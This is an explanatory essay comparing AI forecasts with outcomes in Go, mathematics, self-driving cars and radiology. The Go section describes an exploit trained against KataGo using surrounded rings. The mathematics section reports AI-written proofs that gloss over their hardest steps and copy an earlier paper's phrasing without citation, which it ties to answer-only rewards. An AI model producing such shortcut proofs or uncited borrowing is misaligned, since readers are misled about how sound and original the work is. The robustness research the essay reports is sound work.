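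People disagreed more about whether AlphaGo would beat Lee. In a poll of Go players in January 2016, 71% expected Lee to win, 19% expected AlphaGo to win and 9% thought it too close to call (reported in a later forum thread, pookpooi's *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China* (2017)). Lee himself said he was confident. The main evidence was AlphaGo's games several months earlier against Fan, a much weaker professional.

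Better evidence was available. The International Go Federation's *Deep Learning Takes Computer Go to the Professional Level* called the outcome hard to predict, but noted that AlphaGo could beat the best other programs after giving them a four-stone handicap, which several 9-dan professionals had struggled to do. This suggested that AlphaGo was already at least close to the professionals' level. Brundage extrapolated from the relationship between graphics chips and rating in DeepMind's tests, allowing for the longer thinking time in Seoul. He arrived at a rating of about 3500, roughly the same as Lee's, without counting any improvement since October. The day before the first game, he gave AlphaGo "a very good chance".

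Opinion turned against Lee after he lost the first two games. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave him a 25% chance, but he won the fourth game.

### What "superhuman" leaves out

In October 2017 DeepMind announced a version of AlphaGo trained only by playing against itself. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. Today's strongest program, KataGo, is free to download and is thought to be about three stones stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016.

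Experts have since underestimated people as well. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favor, worth roughly 18 points. He put his chances at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026), and some analysts had suggested he might need as many as six stones. Shin won two of the three games (The Korea Times' *Humans strike back*, 2026). He said he still wasn't confident he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones. Before the match he had called winning without a handicap "currently impossible" (International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*).

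Yet a much weaker player had already beaten KataGo in even games. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 with a trick that researchers had found by training a second program to exploit KataGo's mistakes. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, then surrounds the ring KataGo has formed. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. A beginner might see the danger, but KataGo had had little chance to learn about such rings because they rarely occur in normal games.

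In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training a program on hand-made positions containing the trap, training it over several rounds against new attackers, and replacing the convolutional network with a different design. Some stopped the known attacks, but all failed against a new attacker trained to beat the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring. The defended programs had learned to avoid particular versions of the trap but not to recognise a surrounded ring in general.

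## Mathematics, from school problems in 2021 to open problems in 2026

In less than five years, language models went from scoring slightly below schoolchildren in mathematics to settling one of the field's most famous open questions. Go programs, by comparison, took decades to overtake people. Forecasters made numerical predictions about almost every stage of the language models' rise, so this surprise is unusually well documented.

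### Word problems and competition problems

In October 2021 OpenAI tested a system on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. It got about 55% right, while a small group of 9- to 12-year-olds got 60% on the same problems. The system wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second network, trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones, chose among them.

OpenAI's researchers also estimated that if they only made the model bigger, and accuracy kept rising with size at the rate they had measured, it would need about 10¹⁶ weights to get 80% right, roughly 57,000 times as many as their largest model. Seventeen months later GPT-4 got 92%, and no developer has built a model with anywhere near 10¹⁶ weights.

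Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley released a harder benchmark, MATH, the same year. It has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. A computer science student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40% of a sample right, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist got 90%. The same kind of extrapolation implied that a model would need 10³⁵ weights to reach 40%. Steinhardt (2022) recalls in *AI Forecasting One Year In* that at least one person told the group the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

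In August 2021 Steinhardt's group started a forecasting contest on MATH and three other benchmarks. The group recruited professional forecasters through the platform Hypermind and offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. Forecasters had to give a probability distribution for the best score any system would achieve by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters' central estimate for June 2022, a year later, was 12.7%, but the actual result was 50.3%. That was close to their forecast for 2025, a little over 50%, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high, and it came three years early.

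Google published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due. If it had come out a day later, the forecasts would have looked much less wrong. Hypermind's website also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express on some questions. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, about $2,500 for a forecast without such limits, and they gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50% even in 2026.

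Google's model, Minerva, had 540 billion weights. Google trained it further on scientific papers and web pages full of formulas, had it write out its working, and took the most common answer from many attempts at each problem. Voting helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Suppose a model finds the right answer in 30% of its attempts and spreads the other 70% evenly over ten wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets 7%, so with enough attempts the right one nearly always wins. Voting raised Minerva's score from about 34% to 50%. Even the lower score was more than twice the forecast, and both were far above the extrapolation from model size, which had assumed that methods would stay the same.

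On a test of broad factual knowledge, the best system scored about 68%, against a forecast of 57%, and scores on a video benchmark also rose faster than expected. But progress was slower than forecast on the fourth benchmark, which measures how well programs recognise pictures that someone has altered to fool them.

### Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school students six problems over two days, each worth seven points. Contestants have to write complete proofs, so a model can't succeed just by guessing the final answer.

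In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve, compared their odds that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) puts his own estimate at 8%, made after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky, who spent less time on it, said at least 16%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists gave gold by 2025 a chance of 8.6%, while superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitics, gave it 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*.

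In 2024 a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal level at the International Math Olympiad. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level, with 35 of the 42 points. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes a post by OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who explained that the model worked under the students' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

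The model missed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. Christiano had given a separate 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem by 2025, and that didn't happen. His forecast for gold looks worse, even though he had derived it from his forecast for the hardest problem. Olympiad coaches know that five perfect solutions are normally enough for gold, so a model could win it without solving the hardest problem.

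The same superforecasters had assigned a probability of only 9.3% to the scores that models later achieved on MATH, and the specialists had assigned 21.4%. Both groups therefore underestimated progress in mathematics twice, the superforecasters by more each time.

### FrontierMath and its faulty problems

By 2024 the competition benchmarks were becoming too easy for AI models, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, commissioned a replacement called FrontierMath from professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model can reason at length and run code, but it must submit an exact answer, such as a whole number. A program compares this answer with the correct one, and the argument isn't graded. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

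In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a regular survey known as LEAP, the median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more by then.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, was more bullish than most of its members. He forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and was 94% by September 2026.

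Part of that rise came from repairs to the benchmark. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure rose after human review, and the corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Scores rose across the board, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

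The 40% dates from before the correction and the 94% from after it, so the two aren't directly comparable. Of the 300 problems in the main part of the benchmark, 128 turned out to be faulty, leaving 172 sound ones. A score of 40% means about 120 problems. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, all 120 were among the sound ones, and the model solved about 70% of those. In that case, roughly 30 of the 54 points gained between December and September came from the repairs and 24 from better models. The repairs probably contributed less than that, because some errors may not have changed the expected answer.

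Todd's forecast was too low whichever figure is right, since models beat it on the uncorrected problems, where faults could only have lowered their scores. The expert panel's forecast of 75% is harder to judge, because if the faulty problems were impossible to get right, no system could have scored above 57% until someone fixed them. None of the forecasters seems to have allowed for a faulty answer key.

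### First Proof

A benchmark with exact answers leaves out most of what mathematicians do, and several of them doubted that high scores meant much for research. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians started First Proof to test this. They published ten minor, previously unreleased theorems that they had proved in their own work, and gave everyone a week to prove them with AI.

Just before the results, Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist and one of the eleven organisers, called the idea of AI replacing mathematicians "complete nonsense". He told the Harvard Gazette, in *When you do the math, humans still rule*, that he found it hard to believe current types of model would suddenly produce new insights. Lauren Williams of Harvard, another organiser, said that AI was not yet good at solving problems very different from those already solved.

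Howlett (2026) agreed with them in the first press assessment, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, writing on the day the solutions came out that "Artificial intelligence is not about to replace mathematicians". The organisers had got only two correct proofs from public models. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who had often pushed back against hype about AI, said he had expected two or three.

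A month later, five of the proofs from OpenAI's unreleased model appeared to be correct, as did about six from Google DeepMind's system Aletheia. Together the two systems had solved as many as eight of the ten problems at least in part, according to *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026). Litt now said the performance was higher than he had expected. His forecast had been right for the public models, which ended up with three, but he had based it on the systems he could use, and the companies had better ones.

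OpenAI's result was hard to interpret because people had chosen the best of several attempts on some problems and mathematicians had given feedback. For the second round, in June, First Proof ran every system itself, without human help. Thirty specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and a proof passed if it needed at most minor revisions. The organisers had tested candidate problems on several leading models and kept only those that the models failed to solve.

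| Round in 2026 | Who ran the systems | Solved by the best system | Solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The participants | 5 or 6 | Up to 8, some only in part |
| June | First Proof | 6 or 7 | 7 |
| October | First Proof | 9 | 10 |

The best system in June was ProofCouncil, built by academics in Zurich and Aarhus. ChatGPT wrote the proofs, and a "council" of models from three companies criticised them. Castelvecchi's (2026) report in *Nature* was headlined *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. *Scientific American* gave the AI systems a C–.

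The referees' reports were more mixed than the headlines. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes one solution, to a problem on random processes, that used a new approach and impressed the referees. On a problem in geometry, no system made substantial progress. The systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Three of them solved one problem by adapting a proof from an earlier paper, and several solutions borrowed phrases and notation from that paper without citing it. Many proofs also explained routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest step.

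In October ProofCouncil, now using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten new problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36 (First Proof, 2026). Every problem was solved by at least one of the five systems tested. The problems were different each time, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the organisers had raised the maximum length of the human proofs from five pages to eight and then twelve, which suggests that the test did not get easier.

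The mathematicians' concerns had also changed. In February they asked whether AI could prove such theorems at all. In October First Proof criticized poor writing and missing citations, and raised the concern that mathematicians without money for computing would fall behind. Many of their colleagues were already using the models. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August.

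### Problems that nobody had solved

The First Proof problems had known solutions, even if only the people who posed the problems knew them. Nobody can be sure that an open problem has a solution of manageable length.

Sceptics had good reason to doubt early claims that AI had solved open problems. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the standard list of those problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had only found published solutions he hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post. But in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra along with solutions to ten more open problems,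 and Bloom called them "big news", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Companies choose which successes to announce, so such lists don't show how often a model fails. To measure that, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used a fixed set of 68 open Erdős problems, which Bloom had picked for interest and difficulty. With $300 of computing per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). By the end of October, people and AI systems had solved 17 across all attempts.

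The next success cost far more than $300. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up what causes it. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. The term (u·∇)u can concentrate motion into ever smaller regions, while νΔu smooths it out. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, or whether the smoothing always prevents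 this.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains a proof that a fluid can break down when a smooth force acts on it. The fluid starts at rest. Once the force is applied, a vortex forms, spirals inward and gets longer, thinner and faster without limit, although its total energy stays finite. The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any of four statements as a solution, and this is one of them. The proof doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down in this way with no force acting on it.

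About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked on the problem at once, exchanging messages and running code. They had a proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to rewrite it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars.

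The agents built on work by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to produce a breakdown by stacking infinitely many well-behaved flows on top of one another. Their construction needed a force that was not smooth, which the prize rules exclude, so the remaining step was to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story. OpenAI's staff also steered the work by moving agents to Navier–Stokes after a smaller group had solved a related problem without viscosity, and by passing useful ideas from one group of agents to another.

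Within three months AI had also settled a second of the seven problems, the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it implies that prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. For example, there are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the standard estimate is too high by only about 3,100. The hypothesis guarantees that, however far one counts, this error grows hardly faster than the square root of the number one has reached. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in a notice, *Lean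 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a problem of this class, and 22 years to prove theorems good enough for a top journal. In the next survey, in December 2024, the median forecast for a Millennium-class problem was about 2054, according to Todd. So 21 months before the event, researchers expected it four years later than they had in 2023. Speech researchers had also been most pessimistic just before their own breakthrough.

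The experts on the LEAP panel came closer. In 2025 their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Their median forecast for 2030 was 20%, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. Spread evenly over five years, 20% is a little over 4% a year, and AI did this within about the first year.

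### Why mathematics moved fast

Mathematical answers are easy to check, and developers used this to train models by reinforcement learning, the method by which AlphaGo's policy network had learned from wins and losses. In a simple version, the model makes n attempts at a problem with a known answer. Attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the program calculates

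Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n

Training then makes the steps of attempt i more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. If all eight attempts fail, every Aᵢ is 0 and the model learns nothing, so it needs problems that it can sometimes solve. As it gets better, it can sometimes solve harder problems and learn from those too.

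A correct answer can come from a bad argument, though, and a reward for correct answers doesn't penalise the bad argument. This may be one reason the First Proof solutions justified their hardest steps too briefly.

Checking also makes it worthwhile to try many times. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

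1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, and ten thousand are nearly certain to. Copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places, so their attempts are not independent and the real gain is smaller. OpenAI's agents partly made up for this by sharing what they found.

Ten thousand attempts help little if somebody has to read them all. Litt complained that in the first round of First Proof, the models had produced thousands of pages of garbage along with perhaps eight solutions. Lean removes most of that work, because a small program checks that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A mathematician still has to check that the statement proved in Lean is the intended one, but that statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

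Forecasters already knew in 2021 that computers could check mathematics and that AlphaGo had shown what reinforcement learning could do with a clear score. The ease of checking explains why mathematics moved faster than fields where answers are harder to check, but not why the breakthrough came in 2026 rather than ten years later. The timing depended on how well reinforcement learning would work on language models and how much companies would spend. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. His forecasts fell between the old trend and the faster new one, which then continued.

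Like Hairer and many other mathematicians, he also wrongly expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-class problem by the end of 2027. AI solved FrontierMath and the first open problems within months of each other. Either the gap was narrower than it looked, or much of what people call insight consists of combining known techniques, and AI can keep trying combinations for longer than a person would. The Navier–Stokes proof fits the second explanation fairly well, because much of the approach already existed.

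### Who came closest

Yudkowsky put the chance of Olympiad gold at 16% and Christiano put it at 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by two to one. It favours the specialists' forecast over the superforecasters' by nearly four to one. All of them thought gold was unlikely. Few people predicted that AI would solve open problems, but Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did so in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called the prediction "pure fantasy". A single bold prediction that comes true is weak evidence of skill, because many people make them.

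Forecasters have done better when they changed their minds after a wrong prediction. In February 2026, seven months before the Navier–Stokes proof, Litt wrote that he expected to lose a bet he had made eleven months earlier. He had bet, at odds of three to one, that AI would not by 2030 produce papers matching the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes his statement.

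In July 2022, two weeks after the 50.3% result had surprised his forecasters, Steinhardt published a second forecast, his own probability distribution for the best MATH score a year later. The actual score fell at the 41st percentile of that distribution, slightly below his median, as he reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). He had needed one large surprise to adjust his expectations, and he was forecasting only one year ahead.

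## Capabilities that arrived later than forecast

Many well-known AI forecasts were too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

### The optimism of 1956 to 1973

People who argue that AI always disappoints usually cite forecasts from this period. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original sources and concluded that there was real hype, but later writers often exaggerated how much there was.

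In 1960 Simon gave a date that proved far too early, writing that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in face-to-face services and in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, so he wasn't predicting that everyone would be out of work by 1980.

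Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A 1970 article in Life magazine quotes him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. The article is unreliable in other ways, since it calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and claims that the robot Shakey could roam the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

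The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed his date back sixteen years, and expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Other researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer in which no single component had an easily described job. This description fits neural networks fairly well. In 1963 he wrote that he didn't expect spectacular results from imitating nerve cells within a decade or two, which also proved correct.

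By the mid-1970s most researchers had learned to avoid bold forecasts. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, told a reporter in 1977 that success would take "five to 500 years", a range too wide to be useful for planning. In 1984 senior researchers warned colleagues that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter", coining the term. Muehlhauser cites a search for published forecasts of human-level AI that found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992.

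### What the car makers promised

In September 2012 California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin made a forecast about them. MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012) reports that he expected the cars to be commercially available within a decade, while The World (2016) reports that he said they could be safe to use on public streets within five years.

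Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla, made far more forecasts, and these are some of them:

| Date | Musk's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Teslas will be able to do 90% of miles on their own within three years | Not by 2016 |
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Not by 2017 |
| October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York with no touch of the controls by the end of 2017 | Not by 2017 |
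| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | First paid rides in June 2025, with a safety monitor in the car |
| July 2020 | The basic functions for driving anywhere without human help that year | Not by late 2026 |

Musk's target was usually between a few months and three years away, no matter how many earlier targets had passed. A forecaster who learned from his errors would have started giving later dates. Musk also had cars to sell, so his dates are poor evidence of what disinterested engineers expected. In January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published much more cautious forecasts, which many readers found pessimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he judges that they were slightly too optimistic overall.

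### Driverless services in late 2026

The leading service is Waymo, which grew out of Google's project and is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It was giving 10,000 rides a week in May 2023, eight months after the later of Brin's two deadlines. His ten-year forecast was nearly right if a taxi counts, but wrong if he meant a car that people could buy. Brooks points out that "self-driving car" originally meant a family car that needed no driver, but now usually means a taxi.

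Sceptics soon said they had been right about robotaxis. General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, stopped operating in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* suggested that those who had doubted robotaxis must feel "ultimately validated".

That verdict came too early. Waymo's weekly rides reached 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which extrapolated the trend to a million by early 2026. That forecast was too high. In October 2026 Waymo was giving just over 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 American metropolitan areas and aiming for a million by the end of the year (TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026)).

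Tesla is well behind. Over two weeks in August 2026, a tracking app recorded 170 of its robotaxi rides in Austin, in 54 different cars, and none had a supervisor on board, according to Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). By December its service zone there covered 690 square miles, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026). Tesla owners still have to supervise their cars. The company hopes to change that in the second quarter of 2027, but only for cars that join its taxi network and drive inside the network's zones (UA.News, *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US*, 2026).

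Driverless cars are also not yet a profitable business. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). People still do part of the work. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from the regulator's data that in California that quarter, remote staff helped a stopped car about four times per hundred rides, and nearly half of all miles carried no passenger. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a customer left open.

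### Why the last errors took so long

A speech recogniser that gets 5% of words wrong makes seven or eight mistakes a minute at normal talking speed, and people still find it useful. In the cities where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or one every 4.8 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 400 years to cover that distance.

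At such low rates, rare situations matter more than ordinary driving. If situation i comes up fᵢ times per million miles and the car crashes in a share qᵢ of those cases, its crash rate per million miles is

f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + f₃q₃ + …

Suppose a car drives perfectly except in a thousand kinds of strange situation, each of which comes up once in ten million miles. Together they come up 100 times per million miles. If the car has a serious crash in 1% of them, it has one serious crash per million miles, nearly five times the human rate. A test fleet that drives a million miles will meet only about 95 of the thousand kinds. Its engineers could see almost flawless driving and reasonably, but wrongly, think they were nearly finished.

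Proving safety also takes a long time. A car as dangerous as a human driver would have a 5% chance of covering 14 million miles without a serious crash (e^(−0.21 × 14) ≈ 0.05). A company therefore needs about 14 million miles without a serious crash before it can be reasonably confident that its car is safer, and a major change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

In May 2017 Musk said that working 99.9% of the time wasn't enough for a self-driving car, because nobody should sleep in a car that crashes one time in a thousand. He still expected people to be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years.

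By Waymo's own figures, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 58. Analysts object that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and included less serious crashes. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, though in Austin the cars did worse than people (Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). Overall, there is strong evidence that the cars crash less than human drivers on mapped roads in these cities.

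Rare situations still cause trouble for self-driving cars. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But unlike human drivers, who also rarely meet dark signals, the cars all depend on the same few people for advice. So many cars sent requests at once that the requests piled up and waiting cars blocked intersections.

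### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped bring deep networks to speech and object recognition, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" and that it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this forecast as missed. The number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. In 2025 the field still had a significant shortage of staff, and researchers projected that the supply of radiologists would grow by another 25.7% by 2055 but that the shortage would remain.

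The verdict is fair as applied to Hinton's advice. Training a radiologist takes years, so the shortage of the 2020s would have been worse if hospitals had followed it. But his forecast was about how well machines would read images, which the number of radiologists doesn't measure. He was right on some narrow tests. In January 2020, Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their network had read mammograms more accurately than each of six radiologists.

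Such a test covers one question about one type of image. A radiologist looks for any problem, including ones the referring doctor didn't ask about, compares the image with older ones and the patient's history, and discusses the result with other doctors. A network that beats radiologists at finding breast cancer replaces one part of that work. Approval and integration into clinics also take years. Even if machines read images faster, hospitals may order more scans and still need as many radiologists.

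If "better than radiologists" means better at everything they do with images, Hinton was also wrong about the capability. It is unclear from his sentence whether he meant that. He based a conclusion about jobs on a forecast about accuracy, but that conclusion also needed evidence about hospitals, which image classifiers couldn't provide.

### Laundry, races and Angry Birds

In the researcher surveys that Alexander checked, the forecast dates for several physical tasks moved later. The experts' median date for a robot that folds laundry as well as the best humans moved from mid-2021 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the 2022 survey, a delay of five and a half years. The date for a robot that beats the best humans in a 5-kilometre race moved from 2026 to 2032, so it was ten years away in both surveys. The date for assembling any Lego set moved by only one year, from 2026 to 2027.

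Of these three, only laundry folding was clearly late when Alexander published his results in 2023. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence released a video of a robot taking laundry out of a dryer and folding it. The company's video doesn't show how often the robot fails, or whether it works as well as the best people, the standard the survey used.

Factories have used robot arms for decades, mostly for movements that engineers specify in advance. Companies are now trying to build humanoid robots that can do varied work. In April 2026 Tesla was installing production lines for its humanoid, Optimus, but had not yet unveiled the version it planned to produce. Brooks expects the dexterity of such robots to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, and walking humanoids to stay too dangerous to work close to people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical systems. He has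 a good record on self-driving cars, so his forecast deserves some weight. But in both Go and mathematics, respected experts thought a breakthrough was far off shortly before it happened.

The experts' worst miss in the 2016 survey was their forecast for the video game Angry Birds. They were 90% sure that AI would beat the best players by 2023, but it hadn't.

### Testing the explanations

Low tolerance for error explains much of the delay in driving, but it can't be a general explanation. One wrong step can ruin a proof, yet AI reached research mathematics decades before most researchers expected. A failed attempt at a proof uses only computing time, while a failed attempt on a public road may be a crash. Although a badly folded shirt hurts nobody, laundry folding also arrived later than forecast.

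Speech, translation and image recognition benefited from large collections of recordings, texts and photographs, while nobody had a comparable record of how hands move when they fold a shirt. Games and mathematics also give quick feedback, but this does not fully explain the pace of progress. Progress on Angry Birds was slower than forecast, although a developer can run as many practice games as they want and get a score within seconds. Translation improved rapidly with only crude automatic scores.

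Many of the late cases involve physical action. Robots break things and wear out, and they can practise thousands of times faster than real time only in simulations, which leave out some of what happens in a real kitchen or street. But some late cases, such as reading X-rays and playing Angry Birds, involve no physical action.

Regulation alone can't explain why Tesla was late, although Musk often named regulators as the main remaining uncertainty. Regulation does slow things down, and Tesla's taxis in the San Francisco area must carry a safety driver. But Waymo completed 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 under the same state's rules. Laundry robots were also late, though no regulator stopped anyone from building one.

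Some capabilities arrived late and others early partly because the forecasts were about different kinds of achievement. People promised a car that could drive anywhere and a machine that did better than radiologists, whereas the early achievements were mostly scores on fixed tests. By that standard driving was early too, since a driverless Stanford car won a 132-mile desert race in 2005. Translation would still be late if it had to be reliable enough to need no human editor, as Bar-Hillel demanded.

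Angry Birds doesn't fit this explanation either, because beating the best Angry Birds players is about as well defined a goal as beating the best Go players. The delay may be due to a lack of effort, since the prestige of winning at Angry Birds presumably didn't justify an investment like Google's in Go.

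## How forecasters have scored across many milestones

Since 2016, several groups have asked hundreds or thousands of people long lists of questions about AI and kept all the answers. Compared with single cases such as driving or Angry Birds, these records are a fairer test of who expects too much progress and who expects too little.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

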